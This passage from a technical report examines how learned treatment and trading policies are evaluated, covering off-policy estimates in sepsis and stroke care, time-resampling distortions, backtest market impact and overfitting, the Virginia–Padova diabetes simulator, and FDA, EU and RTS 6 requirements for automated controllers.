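In an earlier study of Imperial College London's AI Clinician, off-duty doctors reviewed the system's recommendations for batches of recent patients, without affecting anyone's care. The next study, *AI Clinician XP2*, would run the system at the bedside in four intensive care units, with an estimated 64 participants, counting doctors and patients together, according to its trial registry entry. A 2026 copy of the entry still lists the study as not yet enrolling. XP2 is meant to test whether the system can run in a working unit. A large randomised trial would have to follow to show whether it saves lives.

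Researchers still test newer policies mainly on past records. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a rule for when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They tested it on 10,217 patients in 227 hospitals not involved in training. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The rule scored better than the doctors' decisions under weighted importance sampling, and the odds of dying were 19% lower when a patient's care matched it.

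This is stronger evidence than the AI Clinician had. A yes-or-no decision is easier to match than one of 25 dose combinations. The researchers also adjusted for recorded differences between patients and checked for associations that should not exist. But the records didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it. Either could affect both the choice of drug and the chance of survival, so the 19% figure may include differences that vasopressin did not cause.

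*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows that a favourable estimate can be fragile. Rhee trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients, so he used FQE. With a reward based mainly on disability after three months and on early worsening, the policy scored 0.0101 better than the doctors (p = 0.0002). When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial health, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

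For a fixed policy, that subtraction should not change the true advantage, because both policies start with the same patients. The fall therefore suggests that the FQE estimate had counted differences in initial health as effects of treatment. Part of the fall may instead be because the new reward also dropped a separate penalty for death and a bonus for a good recovery. A standard check for hidden influences had not revealed the problem. It implied that an unrecorded factor could explain the result only if it were extremely strongly linked to both treatment and outcome. But initial health was in the records, and it had entered the estimate through the reward. This is one researcher's analysis of one registry, but other developers could easily repeat the test.

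An average can also hide the patients for whom a policy does worst. Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated a sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients and found that it improved on the doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex cases. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the system.

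The effect of a recommendation depends on what doctors do with it, but off-policy evaluation usually assumes that they follow it. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) reports that 38 physicians in a mock intensive care unit stopped 83% of deliberately unsafe recommendations but also 29% of safe ones. A certifier would need to know whether a claimed benefit comes from the policy alone or from doctors using it.

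Researchers have since applied language models to the same task. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) keeps the 25 dose combinations and uses FQE on 500 patients kept out of training, so its results are still estimates from records of past care.

### Forcing irregular decisions into fixed time steps

Hospital staff act at irregular times, while most learning programs expect decisions at regular intervals. Researchers usually solve this by averaging the records into blocks of one to four hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026 and found that 43 used data whose timings had been made regular. Of the 50 studies, 45 relied entirely on past records, two tested a policy in a simulator, and three tested one prospectively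 in people.

Averaging can make cause and effect appear to be reversed. Suppose a nurse measures a high glucose level at 9:00 and increases the insulin at 9:14. With four-hour blocks, both events fall between 8:00 and 12:00. To avoid giving the program information from the future, researchers pair each treatment with measurements from the previous block. In the program's data, the insulin increase therefore follows the measurements from 4:00 to 8:00 and comes before the high glucose level. In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients, this reversal affected more than 70% of the cases in which staff adjusted insulin after an abnormal reading.

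The researchers then ran a simulated trial to see how policies trained on such data would perform:

1. They modified the Virginia–Padova diabetes simulator so that each insulin rate stayed in force for a random time between 10 minutes and two hours.
2. They divided 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, six for validation and six for the final test, with equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children in each group.
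3. They trained a controller to stand in for a competent doctor, choosing a version at 70–80% of its best performance to leave room for improvement, and recorded 10 million steps of its treatment.
4. They kept one copy of the data with the original timings and made others with a decision every 10 minutes, two hours or four hours.
5. They trained three learning algorithms 50 times on each copy, then ran the resulting policies on the six test patients. They also used FQE to predict the same results from the records.

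Policies trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated doctor they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. Only policies trained on the original timings consistently improved both time in range and the share of episodes that ended early because of extreme glucose levels. The researchers found a very similar pattern in LavaGap, a simple game in which a program must cross a grid without falling into lava.

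FQE did not detect the harm when the data was grouped into two-hour or four-hour blocks. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the simulated doctor's for policies that only matched the doctor or did worse. The training data and the evaluation data had the same distortion, so the policy's mistakes looked like good decisions. With the original timings, the predictions were reasonably accurate.

That accuracy is probably close to a best case, because the simulated doctor had no unrecorded reasons for its decisions. The random intervals were also unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. The test included only six virtual patients, although there were 50 training runs. The size of the effect in a hospital could be quite different. Still, a developer can avoid this error by testing on records with their original timings, even if the policy learned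 from averaged ones.

### A backtest leaves out the trader's own orders

In a backtest, a program steps through past prices, gives the trading rule only what was known at each moment, and fills its orders at the recorded prices. Those prices don't include any effect the orders would have had on the market. Tests of driving policies that replay recorded traffic have a similar flaw, because the other cars can't react to the car being tested.

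Real orders change prices, an effect called market impact. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. If 2,000 shares are for sale at $50.00 and 3,000 at $50.01, someone who wants 10,000 will use up both offers and pay more for the rest. Other traders may also notice the demand and raise their prices.

A common rule of thumb puts the cost at

impact ≈ σ√(Q/V)

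where σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order and V is the number of shares traded in a day. Researchers have found roughly this square-root pattern in many markets, although the formula needs a multiplier that varies between them. It is set to 1 here.

Suppose a rule buys a $50 stock in the evening and sells it the next day, and the backtest shows an average gain of 0.20%. The stock has a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of 10 million shares. The example ignores fees, uses the formula's result as the average cost of each trade, and assumes the price returns to its original path before the sale.

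| Shares per trade | Backtest profit | Cost of buying and selling, % | Profit after impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | 0.04 | $80 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | 0.13 | about $370 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | 0.40 | −$10,000 |

The rule breaks even at 25,000 shares. A flat allowance for costs would not reveal this. If the developer subtracted 0.05% for each purchase and sale, the largest trade would still appear to make $5,000. The real loss might be smaller if some of the price rise lasted until the sale, but the backtest cannot show that either.

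### The best of many worthless strategies

A backtest can mislead even when the orders are tiny. Testing a trading rule on old prices takes little effort, so a developer can try thousands of rules and keep the one that performs best. This selection effect, called backtest overfitting, also makes the best of 100 equally good controllers look better than it is.

Traders often compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. For a strategy with no real advantage, the annual Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard error of about 1/√y. Multiplying this by the average size of the largest error among the strategies compared, measured in standard errors, gives the best Sharpe ratio to expect from luck alone.

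| Independent worthless strategies | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | Expected best, 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.72 |

Someone who tests 100 useless trading rules on five years of data should expect to find one with a Sharpe ratio above 1, which many investors would consider good.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 to correct for this. It starts with an approximation of the best result expected from N worthless strategies:

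SR₀ = s[(1 − c)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + cΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, c is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The method then measures how far the chosen strategy's ratio, SR, exceeds this benchmark:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

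T is the number of returns, g₃ is their skewness and g₄ is their kurtosis. The last two adjust for returns that aren't normally distributed, such as those of a strategy that makes small gains most days and occasionally loses a lot.

Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, or 0.0945 daily, over five years (1,260 trading days). If the strategies' ratios vary only by chance, their daily standard deviation s is about 0.028 and the benchmark is 0.0713. With normal returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.79, well below the usual 0.95 standard. If the developer had tried only one strategy, the benchmark would be zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio would be above 0.999.

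The correction is stricter than it may seem, because it tests whether the true ratio is higher than the best that luck would produce on average. A more direct test uses the chance that at least one of 100 independent worthless strategies would produce a ratio of 1.5 or more, which is about 4%. The strategy would narrowly pass that test at the 5% level. Both calculations depend on an accurate value for N. The result will be too favorable if the developer forgets 900 failed attempts, and too harsh if they count 100 near-copies of one rule as independent. Neither calculation includes market impact, so a strategy could pass both and still lose money on large orders.

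### Simulated markets that respond to orders

To include market impact, the test needs a market that reacts to the policy's orders. An agent-based simulator can provide this by using many small programs as the other traders, as in ABIDES, which Byrd, Hybinette and Balch introduced in 2019. Some programs might offer to buy and sell all day, some follow price trends, and some trade at random. They send orders to the same simulated exchange as the policy under test, so a large purchase uses up offers and may change what the others do.

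Developers can also train a neural network on the messages that real traders sent to an exchange. The network predicts the next message from the recent ones and the current order book. A developer inserts the policy's orders into the message stream, and the network generates what follows. Errors can build up, as they do in video models of robots.

Developers often check whether such simulators reproduce features of real markets, such as occasional extreme price changes and the clustering of volatile periods. Passing these checks is weak evidence that a simulator models impact correctly, because it can reproduce these patterns without any large orders from the policy. LOB-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Nagy and colleagues, also compares how prices move after particular kinds of order in real and generated data. In its tests, networks that generate one message at a time matched real data better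 than older types of model.

Even a perfect match on that measure wouldn't show that the simulator correctly predicts how prices respond to an order. Traders tend to buy when they expect prices to rise, so prices often go up after large purchases for reasons unrelated to the purchase. A network trained on the records may treat the whole rise as a response to the order. Medical records have the same problem because the sickest patients receive the most drugs. A trading firm could test the simulator properly by sending real orders at randomly chosen times and comparing the price changes with the simulated ones, but orders large enough for the test would be expensive.

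### How medical and market records differ

Neither kind of record shows the outcome of an action that nobody took. But a developer can use recorded prices to calculate almost exactly the profit from buying 100 shares last Tuesday, because such a small order would hardly have changed the price. Patient records don't allow a similar calculation, because a patient's response to a low dose doesn't show what a high dose would have done.

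The recorded price is a poor substitute when a trade is large, because the order would have changed the prices that the backtest replays. The same can happen if many firms adopt the same rule and place small orders at once. In medicine, by contrast, a treatment changes the patient's later condition but usually does not affect how other patients respond to the drug.

This affects how much a small live trial can add. Ten patients who receive a new sepsis treatment are a small sample, but each experiences its full effect. Ten purchases of 100 shares test whether the rule can predict prices, but provide almost no information about the cost of buying 100,000 shares.

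## What medical regulators require of automated controllers

A developer who wants to sell an insulin controller in the United States needs an investigational device exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to try the unproven device on people, and then the FDA's permission to sell the finished product. Simulation can supply most of the evidence for the exemption, but permission to sell depends mainly on results from people who have worn the device.

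### The simulator that the FDA accepted in 2008

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the version of the Virginia–Padova simulator that the FDA reviewed. The simulator's 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) differ in 26 parameters, such as how strongly insulin lowers their glucose.

The developers of the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator generated its 300 virtual patients at random, although the University of Virginia stated in *Commercially Available U.Va. Diabetes Simulator Accelerating the Pace of Research and Development* (2011) that the simulator is based on data from 300 people with type 1 diabetes. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that the developers had reliable statistics on how the parameters vary together only for adults without diabetes. They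 kept that variation and changed some of the averages, for example by assuming that the liver releases more glucose in type 1 diabetes. They made the virtual children more sensitive to insulin than the adults, and the adolescents less sensitive.

Kovatchev's team checked the simulator's results against real patients. The virtual patients reproduced the range of responses to a unit of insulin that doctors see in children and adults, as well as glucose traces from a trial in children. In the simulator, one type of controller also gave too much insulin after meals and caused hypoglycaemia a few hours later, a fault researchers had already seen in people.

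The sensor model includes the delay between blood glucose and glucose under the skin, calibration errors, and noise in which each error resembles the one before. The team compared it with 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients and found no significant difference in the distribution of errors. For instance, 34.6% of real errors and 36.0% of simulated ones were between −10 and 0 mg/dL. This comparison doesn't show whether simulated errors persist for as long as real ones.

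The pump model covers two commercial pumps and the time insulin takes to reach the blood. To demonstrate the model, Kovatchev's team simulated a fault in which a pump empties its 300 units at top speed. Glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, but took over two hours to fall that far in one with low sensitivity. A developer could use these times to decide how quickly a pump alarm has to sound.

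According to *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022), the FDA agreed on 18 January 2008 that researchers could use the simulator instead of animal trials to test control strategies before human studies. On 17 April, based entirely on simulated tests, it allowed the University of Virginia to begin a closed-loop trial in people. That decision permitted a supervised experiment but did not certify any controller as safe for daily use. Kovatchev's team wrote that it would be "premature" to claim an FDA approval label for the simulator itself.

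Other researchers in a consortium funded by a diabetes charity then sent their controllers to the Jaeb Center, a separate research centre with a full copy of the simulator. Cobelli reports that about 16 projects submitted 140 versions, or nearly nine per project. A team that revised its controller after each result was fitting it to the simulator, even though an outside centre ran the tests. For some controllers, the human trial that followed was therefore the first test whose results had not already been used to revise them.

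### More hypoglycaemia in people than in the simulator

Closed-loop trials soon showed that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in real patients than in virtual ones, as Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*.

One cause was the way the 2008 equations treated insulin at low glucose. Experiments had shown that insulin's effect can strengthen as glucose falls below a certain level, so a patient who is already low may drop faster than the old equations predicted. The 2013 version replaces insulin's action on glucose uptake, X, with

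X × (1 + r × risk)

where r is a parameter that varies between patients. The risk term is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's usual fasting level. It rises as glucose falls below that level, and stops rising at 60 mg/dL.

Dalla Man and colleagues also added glucagon, a hormone that counters hypoglycaemia by making the liver release glucose. They weakened the glucagon response in virtual patients who had had diabetes for longer. They lowered the average fasting glucose from 140 to about 120 mg/dL, to match the targets in recent trials, and removed virtual patients with implausible bodies.

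Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, gives a detailed account of how the team compared the two versions with clinical data:

1. Twenty-four adults each spent two periods of 22 hours in hospital, eating dinner and breakfast each time. This produced 96 glucose traces after meals.
2. For each trace, the team gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and the same insulin that the real person had received.
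3. They picked the virtual adult whose glucose followed the real trace most closely.
4. They compared the 96 chosen traces with the real ones.

| Measure | Real patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose, mg/dL | 156.9 | 157.3 | 155.9 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL, % | 33.9 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, % | 4.0 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Hypoglycaemic events | 37 | 32 | 19 |

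Both versions matched the mean glucose to within about 1 mg/dL, yet the 2008 version produced about half of the hypoglycaemic events. Checking only the average would have missed this, the most dangerous error. The team also graded the match with a method designed for glucose sensors, which considers both the glucose level and its rate of change. In the hypoglycaemic range, 86.4% of the 2013 version's points were accurate or had only harmless errors, compared with 40.7% for the 2008 version.

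The 2013 version overcorrected on one measure. Its virtual patients spent about 50% more time below 70 mg/dL than the real ones, a statistically significant difference. For a safety test, overestimating this time is better than underestimating it.

The comparison also favors the simulator more than it appears to, because the team chose each virtual adult after seeing the real trace. It shows that the 100 virtual adults usually include one who responds to a given meal like the real patient, but not that anyone could have picked that one beforehand. The chosen virtual adults differed from their real counterparts by an average of 18% in body weight and 67% in the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. Visentin argues that some of the second difference came from real patients using unsuitable doses. Even so, no single virtual adult could match the same person's responses to both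 dinner and breakfast.

The comparison also replayed recorded insulin doses, so it didn't test how a controller and a virtual patient affect each other. If simulated glucose drifts 20 mg/dL too low, a live controller will reduce the insulin, and the simulated day will differ from the real one in both glucose and dosing. Since all 24 patients were adults, the results provide no direct support for the models of virtual children, which relied on stronger assumptions.

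Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted both versions for a single meal only, so the 48-hour episodes in the running example go beyond the accepted use. In both versions, a virtual patient's parameters stay fixed, so the same meal would produce the same rise in glucose at breakfast, lunch or dinner. Visentin later made insulin sensitivity vary over the day, using seven patterns found in a study of 20 people. Sensitivity was lowest at breakfast on average, but the study was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* describes a 2017 version that includes such patterns and can simulate a full day.

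### Why "FDA-approved simulator" is misleading

The FDA has not approved this simulator in the sense used in US device law, where approval is a decision that a high-risk product may go on sale. Machine-learning papers often say the simulator is FDA-approved, as *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* and *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* do.

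Both papers also used an open-source Python version, identified in the first as Simglucose, which has 30 virtual patients and follows the 2008 equations. It is separate from the program the FDA reviewed and lacks the changes that the developers made after seeing too little hypoglycaemia. Their absence matters especially for a policy that learns by trial and error. If low glucose is too rare in the simulator, the policy gets too few penalties for going near it and may learn to keep glucose closer to 70 mg/dL than is safe in a real person.

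One practical reason to use the open-source version is that the commercial one requires the controller to run inside a particular engineering program, as *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* explains. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* notes that release 3.2 of the commercial version also assumes no daily variation in insulin sensitivity. The commercial version comes with about 30 virtual patients by default, so the number of patients doesn't show which version a study used.

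An accurate description would be: "We used Simglucose, an open-source reimplementation of the 2008 Virginia–Padova simulator. The FDA accepted the original as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments." The developer could then add how many virtual patients were used in training and how many only in the final test. Kwon and colleagues' results on unseen patients show why these numbers matter.

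### How the FDA judges whether a model is credible

The 2008 acceptance applied to one simulator. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) gives manufacturers a general method for any model based on physics, physiology or other known mechanisms. It doesn't cover standalone machine-learning models, which would exclude a neural network that predicts a patient's glucose and the learned video models that some robotics teams use as simulators. Manufacturers can still use evidence from a mechanistic simulator to support a learned controller, because the guidance applies to the model of the patient rather than to the controller.

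The manufacturer begins with the question of interest, which is the specific decision that the evidence should help to make. It then defines the context of use, which covers what the model will do to answer that question, which patients and situations it will represent, and what other evidence there will be. The evidence needs to be stronger when model risk is higher, and that risk combines how much the decision depends on the model with how much harm a wrong decision could do.

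A simulator can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not another. The table applies the method to two hypothetical uses of the insulin controller.

| Step | Two-day hospital trial in 20 adults | Home use by adults and children |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Is the controller safe enough to try under supervision? | Will severe hypoglycaemia be rare enough over years of use? |
| Context of use | Virtual adults with announced meals and equipment faults, replacing an animal trial | Virtual adults and children with forgotten meals, illness and exercise, alongside a clinical trial |
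| Influence of the model | High, because nobody has worn the controller yet | High for rare events that the trial is too small to measure, lower for time in range |
| Harm from a wrong decision | Limited, because staff can give glucose at once | Possibly fatal, because the wearer may be alone and asleep |
| Evidence needed | Realistic hypoglycaemia in adults after a meal | Realistic hypoglycaemia in every age group, over many days |

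Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, since a programming mistake could otherwise change the controller's score without anyone noticing. The developer could halve the simulator's time step and confirm that the simulated glucose trace hardly changes. For Simglucose, the obvious check is to run the same patient, meals and doses through the original simulator and compare the two traces.

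Validation tests whether the equations match reality closely enough for the context of use. The guidance separates it from calibration, in which the developer adjusts the model to fit a set of data. A good fit to those data is weaker evidence than a good match to patients whose data were not used in calibration. The manufacturer also has to consider the uncertainty in the inputs and how closely the validation conditions resemble the context of use. For example, a comparison with data from adults at dinner provides little evidence about how well the model represents a child during a football match.

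The FDA has manufacturers propose and justify their own criteria instead of setting one numerical pass mark for all models. The choice of criterion can determine whether a simulator passes. Suppose a developer requires simulated time below 70 mg/dL to be within 2 percentage points of the real figure. On the clinical data from the 24 adults, the 2008 simulator would pass because it was 1.5 points too low, and the 2013 simulator would fail because it was 2.2 points too high. If the developer instead requires the number of hypoglycaemic events to be within 20% of the real number, only the 2013 version passes. A safety test should also treat underestimates of hypoglycaemia more strictly than overestimates, since underestimates can allow a dangerous controller to pass.

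Cobelli reports that simulation also supported the FDA's 2016 approval of a commercial glucose sensor, the Dexcom G5, for deciding insulin doses without a confirming fingerprick. The simulated trial combined 200 virtual bodies with 100 patterns of behaviour, such as how often people tested their blood, giving 20,000 combinations. Another 20,000 represented people who have trouble noticing hypoglycaemia. Including behaviour improved the trial, because a sensor error does harm only if someone acts on it. But the first 20,000 combinations contained only 200 different bodies, so they provided much less evidence about human physiology than 20,000 different bodies would have.

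### What the controller itself has to pass

On 13 December 2019, the FDA authorised Control-IQ, the first controller in a new category called interoperable automated glycaemic controllers. "Interoperable" means the controller can work with separately authorised sensors and pumps. The FDA (2022) later wrote the category into US regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. The category is in class II, which covers moderate-risk devices. A later product can normally get clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets a list of requirements called special controls.

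The special controls require clinical data that represent the intended users and the situations in which they will use the device. Simulated results can add to these data, but the regulation does not offer them as a replacement. The manufacturer must also:

- show in a study that the intended users can operate the device safely
- specify how accurate the connected sensor and pump have to be
- keep treatment safe when communication fails and when it returns
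- record critical events so that investigators can examine them later
- agree with the makers of the sensor and pump who will handle complaints and report injuries
- collect more data after the product goes on sale, if the FDA considers it necessary.

The communication requirement covers the long interruptions that sticky actions almost never produce. According to a clearance summary hosted by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, the Omnipod 5 controller enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data. It then delivers no more than the wearer's preprogrammed background dose until a valid reading arrives. A developer could test a rule like this in simulation by cutting the signal at the worst moment, such as soon after a large dose. The real hardware also needs testing because a simulated radio link won't have the faults of a real one.

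The FDA issued separate guidance in 2023 on physiologic closed-loop devices, which measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. It covers systems such as automated ventilators and drug infusions, and the general problems they share. Manufacturers should consider how the controller copes with sensor errors, delays and differences between patients, and should design a fallback mode for when it can't work safely. They also need to consider the people supervising the device, because a nurse who has watched it run smoothly for ten hours may take longer to notice that it has stopped.

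### The trials behind products on sale

The main evidence for current products comes from months of home use. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 168 people to either Control-IQ or a sensor and pump without full automation. In *Multicenter Trial of a Tubeless, On-Body Automated Insulin Delivery System*, Brown, Forlenza and colleagues (2021) compared people's results on the Omnipod 5 with their own earlier results. In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, the Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022) tested Beta Bionics' controller, which the FDA cleared in 2023 as part of the iLet system.

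| Controller | Participants | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | 168, randomised | 6 months | Time in range rose from 61 to 71%, and stayed at 59% in the comparison group |
| Omnipod 5 | 241, no comparison group | 3 months | Time in range rose by 15.6 points in children and 9.3 points in adolescents and adults |
| iLet | 326, randomised | 13 weeks | HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell from 7.9 to 7.3%, and stayed at 7.7% in the comparison group |

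The two randomised trials provide stronger evidence of benefit. People who join a study often pay more attention to their diabetes, and a comparison group helps separate this effect from the controller's.

Even these trials are small for measuring rare harm. In the Control-IQ study, 112 people used the system for six months, or about 56 years of use, and none had a severe hypoglycaemic event. By the same rule that applies to 300 simulated runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/56, or about five events per 100 wearers per year. In the iLet trial, the rate of severe hypoglycaemia was 17.7 events per 100 participant-years with the system and 10.8 with ordinary care. There were only about ten events with the system and three with ordinary care, so the difference could easily be chance.

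To show that severe events occur less than once per 100 wearers per year, a manufacturer would need about 300 wearer-years of use without one. This is why the power to require data after launch matters. A good simulator could also help most with this data, by identifying which combinations of missed meals, exercise and faulty readings to look for in real wearers.

### Updating an algorithm after clearance

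A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA (2025) cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm again on 3 December 2025, 176 days after receiving the application. A developer who wanted to retrain a neural network every three months couldn't wait that long for each version.

US law now allows manufacturers to get certain future changes to a device authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance for devices that use artificial intelligence, the FDA asks for three documents: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer also has to state in the plan whether an update would go to every device or differ between users.

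For the insulin controller, a plan might allow retraining on new patient data but keep the network's inputs and the maximum dose fixed. Each update would have to meet preset limits for time in range and time below 70 mg/dL, and the manufacturer would return to the previous version if problems appeared in use. Extending the controller to pregnant women would be a new intended use and need its own review.

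Testing successive updates on the same virtual patients would bring back the selection bias described earlier. The manufacturer could reserve new virtual patients for each update, but these would still share the simulator's equations and any mistakes in them. Recent data from real wearers would be a more independent check.

Some cleared controllers already adjust themselves without a new software version. The Omnipod 5, for example, updates its estimate of how much insulin the wearer needs. The FDA reviewed the rule for this update as part of the algorithm, so a trial can test it over several weeks. A network that rewrites its own dosing rule after each meal would be much harder to review and test, since two wearers could soon have controllers that behave differently.

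### Human trials of learned dosing

People have used learned insulin controllers only in small studies, such as the two pilot trials of neural networks described earlier. When a network imitates an existing algorithm, a developer can measure in simulation how closely their individual doses agree, but this comparison can miss errors that build on each other. If the network's doses are slightly too high, the patient's glucose drifts lower, which may lead to situations that were rare in the training data, where the network's next errors may be larger. The developer therefore also needs to test the network in a closed loop, first in simulation and then in people.

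*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that learned to choose insulin doses by interacting with a patient model learned from hospital records. On past cases, its doses differed from the doctors' by 1.1 units on average. In a trial with 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL).

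The fall is large, but the trial had no comparison group. Patients often enter hospital because their glucose is badly controlled, and regular meals and closer attention would probably have lowered it under ordinary treatment too. The result also doesn't show the sim-to-real gap. The trial measured glucose, whereas the 1.1 units measure how closely the policy's doses matched the doctors'. A policy could differ from the doctors because its doses were better, or match them closely on average and still make one dangerous mistake.

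A developer could learn much more from a trial by publishing a prediction before it begins. The team would freeze the controller, run it on virtual patients with the trial's planned meals, monitoring and duration, and report the predicted time in range and time below 70 mg/dL, with intervals wide enough to reflect the number of human participants. If the simulator predicted 78% in range and 2% below 70 mg/dL, but participants averaged 70% in range and 5% below, the trial would have revealed an error in the simulator as well as a problem with the controller. Refitting the virtual patients to the trial data might help the next version, but it would no longer test the original prediction.

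### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a closed-loop system that measures the patient and largely determines the treatment belongs to class III, the highest-risk class. An independent organisation called a notified body reviews it before sale. The manufacturer normally needs a clinical investigation and must keep collecting clinical data once the system is on sale. The US places such systems in a less strict class, although the evidence behind a given product may be much the same.

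European researchers have also used simulation to get permission for early trials. Cobelli reports that in May 2008, a month after the FDA's decision for Virginia, an ethics committee in Padova approved a human trial entirely on the basis of simulated tests. He argues that small companies and academic researchers are at a disadvantage because Italy has no equivalent to the investigational device exemption.

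A learned controller that needs a notified body's review also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Like the US plans for future changes, the Act allows updates without a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, the developer of a learned insulin controller must still meet the full requirements for a class III device.

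## What financial regulators require of trading algorithms and models

In the EU and the US, a trading firm tests its own algorithm, one of its managers approves it, and the firm keeps records that a supervisor can inspect later. The FDA clears insulin controllers individually, but financial regulators don't do this for trading algorithms. A review as long as the FDA's would be useless for an algorithm that its firm revises every few weeks. Banks' risk models are a partial exception, because a bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses.

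### The EU's rules, from the first test to the kill switch

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out the EU's testing requirements for trading algorithms. They apply to both learned and hand-written algorithms, but exempt an algorithm that only decides what to buy or sell if people place the orders manually.

Under Article 5, a firm needs a clearly defined method for developing and testing an algorithm before it deploys or substantially updates one. The method has to ensure that the algorithm

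- does not behave in unintended ways
- meets the firm's obligations under RTS 6
- complies with the rules and systems of the exchanges and other trading venues it uses
- does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets, and can be switched off if necessary.

A person chosen by senior management then authorises the deployment.

The requirement about disorderly trading is the hardest to test. A backtest can't test it, so the firm needs a simulated market that reacts to orders. RTS 6 doesn't specify how realistic that market must be or set a minimum number of runs, and it doesn't require firms to test on market periods that they did not use to develop the algorithm. One firm might run its algorithm 20 times on data from a calm month and another 20,000 times through simulated crashes, and both could report that they had tested it for stressed conditions.

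Article 6 requires firms to run conformance tests, which check that an algorithm interacts as intended with the venue's matching logic (the program that pairs buyers with sellers) and processes the venue's data correctly. The firm must repeat the tests before each deployment or material update, and whenever the venue makes a material change to its own system. The tests should catch an algorithm that reads prices in pence as prices in pounds, but they don't show whether the strategy makes money.

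Firms must run most of the other tests in an environment separate from production, the live system of software, hardware, market data and risk controls. Article 7 lets a firm build this environment itself or use one from a venue or vendor, but the firm remains responsible for the testing. Separation keeps test orders out of the real market, but it also allows the test environment to differ from production. If the live servers have an older version of the software or a slower data feed, for example, the firm has tested a different system from the one it will run.

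Article 8 of RTS 6 covers the first days of live trading. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of venues. The Commission's introductory text calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring, but RTS 6 gives no figures and no timetable for raising the limits. Since small orders provide little evidence of the market impact of large ones, it would be safer to raise the limit on order size in steps and compare the real trading cost with the predicted cost at each step.

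Article 9 requires the firm to review its algorithms, controls and approval process once a year and write a validation report. The risk management staff draw up the report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. This separates the people who judge the algorithm from the people who trade with it, although they all work for the same firm.

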